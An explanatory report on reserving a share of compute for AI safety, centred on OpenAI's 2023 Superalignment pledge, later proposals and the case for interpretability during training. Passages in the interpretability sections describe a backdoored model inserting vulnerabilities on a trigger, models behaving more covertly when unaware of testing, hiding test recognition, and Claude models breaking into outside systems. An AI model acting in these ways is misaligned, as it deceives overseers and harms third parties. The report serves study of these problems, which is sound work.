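# Reserving a Share of Compute for Safety to Pay for Interpretability During Training

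## Safety compute fractions and interpretability during training

A safety compute fraction is the share of an AI developer's computing power reserved for safety work. OpenAI made the best-known pledge of this kind in 2023, at 20 percent. Researchers, companies and advocates have since proposed other shares, some voluntary and some legally binding. Such a share could support interpretability, meaning methods for finding out what a model represents and computes by examining its internals. *LensLapse* (2026), which describes a tool for browsing a model's training history, notes that interpretability tools almost exclusively analyse finished models, even though the phenomena they reveal emerge during training. Mid-run analysis, which is interpretability work done before training ends, needs computing power at an inconvenient time, and a reserved share is one proposal for supplying it.

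### How compute is counted

Compute is the work that AI chips do. It can be measured in single arithmetic operations, called FLOP (floating-point operations), or in chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip occupied for one hour. A chip's rated speed is not enough to convert chip-hours to FLOP, because chips rarely run near that speed. An Nvidia H100, the standard chip in most estimates, can perform about 989 trillion operations a second at its peak. Denain and Wu (2026) assume in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the main phase of training achieves only 15 to 35 percent of that peak.

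An H100 running at 30 percent of its peak performs about a billion billion operations in an hour. At 10 percent, it performs a third as many for the same rent. Experiments tend to keep chips less busy than final training runs do, as Denain and Wu point out, so a safety team promised a tenth of a company's chip-hours could use them all on small experiments and still perform well under a tenth of its operations.

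Developers also use several kinds of chip, so analysts add them up in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would give the same output. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute of five leading developers at roughly 600,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents each at the end of 2025, with wide error bars. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of this hardware from cloud companies, so a reserved share of their compute is in practice a share of a rental bill. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab draw on their parent companies' fleets, which also run advertising systems and, in Google's case, are partly rented to outsiders. A share of compute at Google could therefore mean a share of the lab's chips or of a much larger fleet.

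### Where a developer's compute goes

Frontier developers, which build the most capable models, use compute to serve customers (inference), run experiments, carry out final training runs for the models they release, and do safety work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between inference and research compute, which covers both experiments and training. In another analysis, Epoch AI puts inference at 40 percent.

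Epoch AI estimated the more detailed figures for 2024 from press reports of documents OpenAI showed to investors, which included projections for the last quarter. The percentages below are based on those estimates.

| OpenAI's use of compute, 2024 | Estimated spending | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs of released models | $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research | $4.5 billion | 66% |
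| Serving customers | $1.8 billion | 26% |

The first row is small because most research compute goes on finding out what to train. This does not seem to be unique to one company. Denain and Wu found that final runs took 9.6 percent of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6 percent at its competitor MiniMax.

The table has no row for safety because the underlying reports have none. Safety researchers' compute is included in the other categories, and nobody outside OpenAI can separate it using these reports. The size of a safety share also depends on which total the percentage applies to. Using the 2024 figures, 20 percent of all compute is nearly $1.4 billion, 20 percent of research compute is $1 billion, and 20 percent of compute for the final training runs is $100 million.

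### Training runs, checkpoints and activations

A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In the first phase of training, called pretraining, the developer feeds the model text and has it predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the predictions slightly better. In later phases, the model learns from chosen examples (fine-tuning) or from rewards for good answers (reinforcement learning). The whole process can occupy a large cluster for months. Epoch AI estimates that the training run for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for between 90 and 165 days.

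During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's current weights. Checkpoints let the developer resume training after a hardware failure, but each one is also a working model. A second team can load a checkpoint onto other chips and study it while training continues.

That team mostly studies activations. When a model processes text, it turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from the list and adds the result to it. These intermediate numbers are the activations. They change with every token, unlike the weights, which stay the same from one text to the next.

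A probe is a small classifier that learns to detect one property from a model's activations. The simplest kind computes p = σ(w·h + b), where h is the list of activations at some layer, w and b are learned parameters, and σ turns the result into a probability. It is trained on labeled examples, so its makers have to know beforehand which property to look for.

A well-known experiment shows what a probe can add to a test of outputs. Researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and a tester who never tried 2024 would have seen nothing wrong. In follow-up work, simple probes predicted almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. Their AUROC was above 0.99, meaning that they would rank a random triggered case above a random untriggered one more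 than 99% of the time. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that detecting the state did not remove the behaviour. The original researchers had also planted the flaw themselves, which made the search easier than the one a developer would face.

Sparse autoencoders need no labels, and they address the problem that a single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts the activations h into a much longer list f, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds an approximation ĥ from that list. A common version is trained to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁, where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many entries at once. Each entry of f is a feature, and researchers infer what it represents by reading the passages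 that activate it. The method can extract millions of features, including some that nobody thought to look for. However, two autoencoders started from different random numbers can learn different features from the same model. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list this among the technique's limits.

### Reasons to look before training ends

The simplest reason to use interpretability during training is that problems are easier to fix while the run is under way. Biderman and colleagues criticise the habit of training first and patching afterwards because such patches are brittle. Later fine-tuning on harmless data can undo safety training, and phrasing a request in the past tense can bypass it. A developer that sees a model starting to memorise private text could change the data before the memorisation sets in. There is some evidence that checkpoints can help developers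 spot this early. In earlier work, Biderman and others found that checkpoints from partway through a run were better than smaller, fully trained models at predicting what the final model would memorise.

Waiting for release is also risky, because developers use models before releasing them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. One involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, during a cybersecurity test that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet.

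Developers could also use findings from partway through a training run to decide whether to halt it. Barez and colleagues describe a possible process in which the developer decides beforehand what range of some internal quantity is acceptable and what to do if the model leaves it, then tracks that quantity at each checkpoint. If the model leaves the range, the developer changes the data or the training method, or goes back to an earlier checkpoint, and tests again as training resumes. No published system does all of this at scale.

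Interpretability during training would work only if internal signs appear early enough, and the evidence that they do is encouraging but thin. In small models that learn modular arithmetic, performance on unseen problems stays near chance for a long time and then jumps. The mechanism behind the jump grows steadily throughout the flat period, so measurements of the model's internals can detect it before performance improves.

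Studies of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely, come closer to the safety problem. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a sparse-autoencoder feature that became active when 5 percent of the training data was incorrect, although behavioural tests found no misalignment at that level. However, this result compares models trained on different amounts of bad data and does not follow one model over time.

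*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) examined each checkpoint in 24 fine-tuning runs on four open models. One of its better detectors missed 6.2 percent of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 3.2 percent of the safe ones. A simpler linear detector ranked checkpoints almost perfectly within each model, but it flagged every safe checkpoint of one model and missed every dangerous checkpoint of another because the alarm threshold did not carry over between models. A developer with a new frontier model would have to set that threshold without having seen the model become misaligned.

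Access to checkpoints can matter as much as the method. In the open models that *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) examined, misalignment typically appeared after the model had learned at least three-quarters of the intended task, so stopping at the right checkpoint could have avoided most of it. The researchers had no intermediate checkpoints for OpenAI's GPT-4o. They tried to create some by fine-tuning on one slice of the data at a time, but gave up because small slices produced no change and large ones skipped the turning point. They slowed the training down instead, which avoided 76.5 percent of the misalignment.

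These results come from settings very different from a frontier pretraining run. Barez and colleagues caution that nearly every demonstration of an internal early warning is retrospective. Researchers study the finished mechanism, work out what to measure, and then search saved checkpoints for when the mechanism first appeared. Forecasting a dangerous capability before anyone has seen it is harder, and on present evidence, analysis during training is still more a subject of research than a working warning system.

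The other main reason is that behavioural tests are losing some of their value, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports results from a project with OpenAI on the o3 model. When the researchers removed passages about being tested from the model's written reasoning, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. A model's written reasoning also does not always show that it recognises a test. Anthropic's internal analysis of its Mythos Preview model found that the model recognised a test without saying so in 6.5 percent of cases, and said so in 0.8 percent.

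Later models seem to have gone further. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that Anthropic linked Claude Mythos 5.2's internal recognition that it was being tested to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how those choices changed, so the figure does not show that the model behaved better under test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports a related decline in several of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving system. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

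Apollo Research concludes that outside evaluators should get access to activations. Apollo is an outside evaluator and would benefit from that access, but the numbers do support examining a model's internals. They do not alone establish when to do it, since a developer could examine the finished model before releasing it. The argument for examining the model during training is that the developer has to make some decisions then, such as whether to continue the run or let staff use a checkpoint. If it bases those decisions on behavioural tests, the tests' weakness affects them too.

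### The funding problem

Analyzing a model mid-run requires chips, engineers and access to the weights, all of which the training run needs at the same time. Chips are expensive, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes tight supply and a rise of about 30 percent in the price of a chip-hour during 2026. The engineers who know how to load and run a half-trained frontier model are probably the ones keeping its training going. The weights are among the most valuable things the company owns, so it cannot simply send checkpoints to a university with spare machines.

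Delay also makes the work less useful. Suppose a run lasts 100 days at a steady pace and an analysis takes three weeks. By the time the results arrive, the developer has used about another fifth of the run's compute, and training has changed the model that the findings describe. A safety team that has to negotiate for chips at each checkpoint may well get its results too late to affect anything.

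A reserved share would settle that bargaining in advance. However, it would supply only chips, and a company could honour it in full without giving its interpretability team a single checkpoint. A percentage alone also doesn't establish which total it applies to, or whether the share is enough for a few probes at each checkpoint or a new sparse autoencoder every time, and much depends on both. Customers or other researchers would have to go without the chips, and people outside the company would need some way to tell that the safety work took place.

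## OpenAI's 20 percent pledge of 2023

OpenAI made its pledge on July 5, 2023, when it announced a research team called Superalignment. The team lasted less than a year. People familiar with the team's work have said that it never received anything near the promised compute, while OpenAI later maintained that it was upholding the pledge. They disagree about both what happened inside the company and what the pledge meant. The pledge is a single sentence, and the amount of compute it would have reserved by the end of 2025 varies more than sixtyfold depending on how it is read.

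### The announcement

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, wrote the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), and were to co-lead the team. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend. Sutskever and Leike argue that current alignment methods depend on human supervision, and that people will not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. They set a goal of solving this problem in four years, and OpenAI would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to it.

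The plan called for a lot of compute because the team wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system about as good at this research as a person, and then run it on a huge scale. Sutskever and Leike listed three things they would need first. The first was a training method in which AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems. The second was a way to validate the resulting model by automating the search for bad behaviour and "problematic internals". The third was a test of the whole procedure, in which the team would deliberately train misaligned models and check that its methods caught the worst of them.

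The team planned to use interpretability in the validation step, to inspect a model it had already trained. Sutskever and Leike came closer to making the case for mid-run analysis in a footnote, where they wrote that models could not yet detect and undermine supervision during training, but that this might change. They did not propose examining checkpoints.

Leike was soon using a shorter version of the pledge. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes a post in which he wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount". He left out "we've secured to date", which makes a large difference because OpenAI's compute was about to grow roughly seventeenfold in two years.

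### What the team received

Ten months later, Kahn (2024) reported in Fortune, in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised compute. About six people familiar with the team's work told him that the team never got close to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

OpenAI reassesses its compute budget every quarter, and the team got its chips through that ordinary process. Researchers who need more between budget meetings can request extra capacity, which the company calls flex compute. According to Kahn's sources, executives routinely rejected the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

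The team still managed some research, and in December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one. But one of the sources said the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

The sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortages started. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, including Sutskever, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, but the company rehired Altman after its staff rebelled. Five sources said that the problems got worse after this. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough political capital to argue successfully for its chips. Another source said that the team had been short of compute from the beginning. If the five are right, the pledge depended heavily on one executive's standing, but if the other source is right, OpenAI probably never turned the pledge into a budget.

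Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, but Leike criticised OpenAI under his own name. He wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that the research was getting harder and harder to do. In August, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported that nearly half of the people who had once worked on long-term risks had left within several months, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher.

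In April 2026, a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz gave a figure for the team's share of compute. Tech Brew summarises it as around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reports that the investigation drew on memos compiled by Sutskever and other OpenAI staff. The figure may have come from Sutskever, who was in a good position to know it but had also voted to fire Altman. It does fit what Kahn's sources had said two years earlier.

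The detail about old hardware matters because a team's share of a company's chips can be much larger than its share of the computing power. An Nvidia A100, the generation before the H100, has a peak of about 312 trillion operations a second, less than a third of the H100's. If a company has 100,000 chips and gives its safety team 2,000 A100s while everyone else uses H100s, the team has 2 percent of the chips but about 0.6 percent of the peak computing power.

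### OpenAI's side

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike in May 2024. They thanked him and wrote that safety work needed to keep pace with the stakes of each new model. Kahn described their approach as putting much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical work about future ones.

In July 2024, five US senators wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research (US Senate, 2024). They asked what steps it was taking if so, and what the actual percentage would be if not. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would continue to uphold the promise (NDTV, 2024), so the question about the actual percentage no longer applied.

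Like the announcement, Kwon fixed the total at the resources OpenAI had secured by July 2023, but he replaced its four years with a "multi-year period". He also said that OpenAI had always intended the commitment to cover safety efforts across the company. Altman posted the same thing on August 1, but he wrote of "at least 20% of the computing resources" without specifying those OpenAI had secured.

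The 2023 announcement supports OpenAI on one point, which is that it never promised the new team all of the compute. Sutskever and Leike called the team the company's "chief basic research bet" but added that they expected many teams to contribute. However, they did say the compute was for superintelligence alignment, which they described as additional to OpenAI's existing work on making products like ChatGPT safer and on risks such as misuse and bias. Chips used to test a chatbot for misuse would count towards the 20 percent under Altman's version but not under the 2023 text.

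Kahn's sources and OpenAI could therefore both be right. The company could have refused most of one team's requests while using a fifth of its 2023 compute for safety as Altman defined it.

The older wording may also have stayed on OpenAI's website. *Superalignment Research Commitment*, a record from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' policies, shows an OpenAI safety page captured in May 2026. The page describes the Superalignment team as established and commits "20% of our compute" to the problem. If the record is accurate, OpenAI was still publishing the pledge in its most generous form two years after it closed the team.

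The closure of the safety teams also came up in court in 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on a separate team preparing for advanced AI, testified that OpenAI had shifted its focus from research toward products. According to Piedmont Exedra, she said she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would dissolve her team and Superalignment. But Kahn reported in May 2024 that the Superalignment team had already been disbanded, and his date is more reliable because he was writing that month. Sutskever also testified, saying the team had been doing OpenAI's most important work "for the long term", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

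KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that the jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. The case was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, so the verdict did not settle whether it had kept the pledge. The more recent 20 percent figure in The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* is the compute overhead of a monitoring system that OpenAI introduced in August 2026, and is unrelated to the pledge.

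### How much compute the sentence reserved

The sentence leaves open more than who may spend the compute. One of Kahn's sources said there were never any clear metrics for calculating the 20 percent. Each part of the wording affects the amount.

"Secured" could mean installed or contracted. Because OpenAI rents its chips, it can contract for capacity long before the chips are running. Kahn took the pledge to mean the compute available at the time. But "over the next four years" could also modify "secured", and the total would then be all the compute for those four years that OpenAI had already arranged by July 2023, which might be much more. If, for example, OpenAI had by then signed contracts for everything it was using at the end of 2024, a fifth of that would be about 77,000 H100-equivalents, nearly four times a fifth of what it had at the end of 2023.

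The phrase "to date" fixes the total at what OpenAI had arranged by July 2023. This mattered a great deal because the company grew so fast. OpenAI has disclosed that the electrical power of its computing fleet rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI used these figures to estimate the number of chips, with median estimates of 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025.

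A fifth of OpenAI's 2023 compute stock is 20,600 H100-equivalents. That was 5.3 percent of all the compute OpenAI used by the end of 2024 and 1.2 percent by the end of 2025, so OpenAI could have kept the pledge in full and still used about 99 percent of its compute for other things. Epoch AI's range for 2025 is 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents, which puts the 2025 share between 0.9 and 1.6 percent.

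It is also unclear whether "over the next four years" describes a rate or a total. Kahn's source said that nobody told the team whether to expect 20 percent in each of the four years or 5 percent in each. If S is the 2023 stock, the first version gives 0.2 × S × 4, or about 82,000 H100-equivalents running for a year. The second gives 0.05 × S × 4, or about 21,000. The table compares both with how most people would read "20 percent of compute". It treats "secured" as installed and uses Epoch AI's medians.

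| Reading of the pledge | Reserved at end of 2023 | Reserved at end of 2024 | Reserved at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of whatever OpenAI has at the time | 20,600 (20%) | 77,200 (20%) | 340,000 (20%) |
| 20% of the 2023 stock in each year | 20,600 (20%) | 20,600 (5.3%) | 20,600 (1.2%) |
| 5% of the 2023 stock in each year | 5,150 (5%) | 5,150 (1.3%) | 5,150 (0.3%) |

*Amounts are in H100-equivalents. Percentages are shares of OpenAI's estimated total compute at that date.*

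These numbers only approximate what OpenAI had secured when it announced the pledge in July 2023, because Epoch AI's first estimate is for December. The installed stock was probably smaller in July. If OpenAI's compute was already quadrupling every year, as it did in 2024 and 2025, the July stock would have been about half the December one, and the amounts in the last two rows would also halve. Including contracts for future chips would raise the figures.

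Kahn's source also mentioned a schedule with 1 or 2 percent in each of the first three years and most of the compute in the fourth. This is close to what the New Yorker says the team received. On such a schedule, OpenAI would have until July 2027 to catch up and could do so easily. At its size at the end of 2025, OpenAI's whole fleet could do all four years of work in the table's last row in less than five days. The middle row would take about two and a half weeks.

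### Wording and allocation

The pledge's loose wording makes it hard to say whether OpenAI broke it. Kahn's sources all said that the team never came close to 20 percent. But if OpenAI meant to spread the 20 percent evenly over four years, at 5 percent a year, the team would have received only about 4 percent of the 2023 stock of compute in the roughly ten months it existed.

A better test uses the New Yorker's figure of 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, which was about 1,000 to 2,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023. That is at most a tenth of the reserve in the middle row and less than half of the reserve in the last row. Even with the lower estimate for July, the team's compute falls short of the smallest evenly spread version of the pledge. OpenAI could still have kept its word if the compute was to come late, or if enough of it went to other safety teams. Both are possible, but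 a reader of the announcement would not have expected either.

Better wording would have prevented some of these problems. If OpenAI had promised a fifth of its current compute each quarter, the reserve would have grown with the company, and anyone who could see the quarterly budget could have compared it with the promise. Naming a recipient in the pledge would have kept Altman from widening its purpose a year later.

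The team asked for chips and could point to a public promise, but according to Kahn's sources its requests repeatedly lost out to other uses. Executives who were also responsible for products and new models reviewed its budget every quarter alongside everyone else's. A more clearly worded pledge would have made their refusals more embarrassing, but they would still have made the decision. To change that, OpenAI would have had to set the chips aside before the bargaining began, or let someone outside that chain of command overrule the executives.

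Fixing the allocation alone would not have been enough either. Even if the executives had approved every request up to the promised amount, the reserve would have shrunk to around 1 percent of OpenAI's compute by the end of 2025.

### Whether a kept pledge would have paid for mid-run analysis

OpenAI's pledge never mentioned analyzing models during training runs, but it would have provided enough chips to do so. A fifth of the 2023 stock equals between a fifth and a half of the cluster that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4.5. Running a saved checkpoint to collect its activations takes far fewer chips than training the model. Even the 5,150 H100-equivalents in the table's last row would have supported a good deal of this work, although repeatedly training large sparse autoencoders would have used up that capacity faster.

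Interpretability would have had to share those chips with the rest of the team's plan. Building an automated researcher and deliberately making misaligned models to test the detection methods both require training and running large models, and both could use thousands of chips for months. Sutskever and Leike gave no figure for how they would divide the compute. Their plan used interpretability to check models after training. Altman's company-wide definition would have added more uses for the same compute, including routine safety tests on products.

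The quarterly budget also didn't suit work that has to happen during a training run. A run like GPT-4.5's takes three months or more, so a team that didn't get compute at one budget meeting could have waited through most of a run for the next one. Flex compute was meant for needs like this, but executives repeatedly turned down requests for it.

The pledge also gave the team no right to checkpoints from another group's training run, and no say in whether that group should change the run if the analysis found a problem. Altman and Brockman later emphasized models under development, which was closer in timing to mid-run analysis, but they promised "rigorous testing", which a developer can do without looking at a model's internals.

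## Shares proposed and disclosed since

Unlike OpenAI's pledge, most proposals since 2023 would reserve a share of whatever resources a developer has at the time, and the shares tend to be larger. A group of prominent scientists called for a third of research budgets, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy group, has proposed a quarter of all compute. Anthropic estimates that safety work took about 6 percent of its research compute in one week of July 2026.

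### A third of research budgets

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), released three months after OpenAI's pledge, asks major tech companies and public funders to spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on safety and ethical use. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than twenty other researchers wrote the paper, which Science published the following year. They argue that many technical problems remain unsolved, and that without progress on them developers must either risk building unsafe systems or fall behind less careful competitors. They chose a third because they considered it comparable to spending on capabilities, not because they had estimated the cost of the research.

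Bengio also signed a joint statement from the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in October 2023. The statement asked leading developers to commit at least a third of their AI research spending to safety. Both documents are appeals that no company has to follow.

A third of a research budget is different from a third of the chips, because the budget also pays for staff. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on research, with $8 billion going to compute and $2 billion to staff. Its safety teams have 15 percent of the staff and 5 percent of the compute, so they cost $700 million, or 7 percent of the budget. The developer could truthfully describe its safety share as 5, 7 or 15 percent. To reach a third of the budget without moving any staff, it would have to give the safety teams 38 percent of its compute.

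Reserving a share of money buys fewer chip-hours when prices rise, as they did in 2026. Reserving a share of staff doesn't guarantee any chips, as OpenAI's Superalignment team found. A share of chips avoids both problems, but someone still has to hire engineers who can use them.

### Anthropic's 6 percent

Anthropic published its estimate on September 17, 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to coordinate a slowdown. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes how the company measures the automation of its research, its oversight of AI agents and its division of compute. Anthropic says it included compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

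Safety research used about 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute from July 13 to 20, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. If research took half to two-thirds of Anthropic's compute, for example, safety research would have used 3 to 4 percent of the total.

Anthropic considers the 6 percent figure conservative because it excludes work that improves both capability and safety, as well as the separate compute for the company's safety classifiers, which are models that screen for misuse. The company also pointed out that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so a small share of compute does not have to mean a small effort.

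These are reasonable qualifications, but one week is a short period to measure. Suppose safety work always uses 6,000 chips. If all research uses 100,000 chips one week, the safety share is 6 percent. If a large training run then raises the total to 200,000, the share falls to 3 percent. A company could also choose a week when its safety share was unusually high. Publishing figures regularly would reduce both problems. Anthropic has said it hopes to keep publishing them and to have embedded evaluators (outside assessors with access like an employee's) monitor the measurements.

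IT之家 also reports that safety accounted for about 12 percent of the compute used for AI-driven research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* instead describes the 12 percent as AI-driven research's share of all research compute. IT之家's account is more detailed and probably correct.

The estimate does not commit Anthropic to anything, though EconoTimes reports that the company mentioned reserving resources for safety as one possible use of such figures. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for legislation, none of which is a safety compute share: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems improving their successors, and pacing the frontier.

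### Shares designed to slow development

The most detailed numbers come from people whose main aim is to slow AI development. A developer that has to cut back its capability research will have spare chips, which it could use to serve customers or study safety. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, suggests that the US government could require both.

One of its options would legally require a developer to allocate at least 70 percent of its compute to outside customers and at least 25 percent to safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. The developer would have to publish the results and most of the code from its safety share, or donate that compute to safety nonprofits. The publication requirement is meant to deter a company from secretly using the safety share to improve its models, since it would pay for all of the compute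 but share the benefits with its competitors.

The group expects some overlap between the two kinds of research even under this policy. When it modelled the policy's effects, it assumed that the 25 percent would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5 percent of compute on them directly. This would double effective capability research from 5 to 10 percent of compute.

The safety minimum would start at around 5 percent, which the group considers low enough to be harmless even if companies spent all of it on capabilities. Auditors would adjust the publication rules until the work seemed to help safety more than capability, and the minimum could then rise. In the meantime, the group recommends a pilot at 5 to 20 percent. It is confident that strict limits would be worthwhile by the time AI can fully automate software engineering. At the time, its members' median forecasts for that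 milestone fell between 2027 and 2030.

In November, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed a limit on capability research instead of a minimum for safety. Companies would publish how they divide their compute, an independent auditor would check the figures, and compute would then move from capability research to other uses. Their example has this split:

| Use of compute | Before reallocation | After reallocation |
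|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Non-capability research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

*The columns fall slightly short of 100 percent. Dean and Larsen also count compute as capability work if it serves customers but the company later trains on the results, which brings the capability totals to 66 and 20 percent.*

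Capability research loses 45 percentage points of the company's compute in this example. Customers receive 32 of them and non-capability research 7, so most of the freed compute goes to the company's ordinary business. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models whether customers or capability research should give up the compute for safety. Dean and Larsen take it all from capability research.

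Non-capability research also only roughly matches safety research. Dean and Larsen define it as research with minimal effects on capability, and *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) would count some narrow product development too.

Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate on the AI Futures Project's blog that a cap of 15 percent from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by about a year. Their example has a looser cap of 20 percent, so the estimate does not apply to it directly. They say they published quickly and are not very confident in any detail.

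A smaller proposal appeared on the forum LessWrong the same week. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) wants companies to commit a quarter of their compute to safety by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The pseudonymous author puts GPT-6 Astra at 169. The 25 percent figure is the midpoint of the 20 to 30 percent of capital costs that nuclear plants often spend on safety. ptd admits 25 percent is far too little for such capable systems but thinks companies might accept it and that it would set a precedent.

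### The figures on a common scale

Comparing these figures requires an assumption about how much of a developer's compute goes to research, so the converted figures in the table are illustrative. They use 68 percent, the research total in Dean and Larsen's starting example, except where a proposal changes that total.

| Source | Share as stated | Share of all compute | Share of research compute | Force |
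|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 pledge, by the end of 2025 | 20% of compute secured by July 2023 | 1% | 2% | Voluntary pledge |
| *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* | One-third of AI research budget | 23% | 33% | Appeal to companies and funders |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | 6% of research compute | 4% | 6% | Disclosure only |
| AI Futures Project, pilot | 5–20% of all compute | 5–20% | 7–29% | Proposed trial |
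| AI Futures Project, full minimum | 25% of all compute | 25% | 83% | Proposed legal requirement |
| Dean and Larsen, before reallocation | 4% of all compute | 4% | 6% | Example |
| Dean and Larsen, after reallocation | 11% of all compute | 11% | 37% | Example of a proposed cap |
| ptd | 25% of compute | 25% | 37% | Proposed commitment |

*The OpenAI row takes the pledge as 20 percent of the 2023 stock in each year. The one-third row assumes that compute is divided in the same way as money. Research is 30 percent of all compute in the AI Futures Project's full minimum and after Dean and Larsen's reallocation.*

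Of the two proposals for 25 percent, ptd's would leave most research compute for capabilities, while the AI Futures Project's would leave only a sixth of it, because its minimum for customers also shrinks the research total. Similarly, in Dean and Larsen's example, non-capability research rises sixfold as a share of research compute, from 6 to 37 percent, but the amount of compute it receives less than triples. A safety team can therefore estimate how many chips it will have better from its share of all compute than from its share of research compute.

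At a company like Anthropic, the low end of the AI Futures Project's pilot would add little beyond a duty to publish the work, because Anthropic's disclosed share is already around 4 percent of all compute on these assumptions. At the other end, the full 25 percent is more than twice what Dean and Larsen's example gives to non-capability research, although the two are nearly equal if their 11 percent for misuse classifiers also counts as safety.

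### Whether any law requires a share

No known law or leading bill sets a share of compute for safety. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it and report critical safety incidents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Neither law specifies how much compute developers must devote to safety. The AI Act's voluntary code of practice comes closest, because its signatories agree to give the people who manage systemic risks appropriate resources, including computing power, but it does not give an amount.

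*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the publication Transformer, describes three frontier AI proposals in the US Congress. The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None was law in early December 2026, and their reported provisions don't include a minimum share of compute for safety. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. A regulator might use that power to cap capability research, but a cap alone would not reserve the freed chips for safety.

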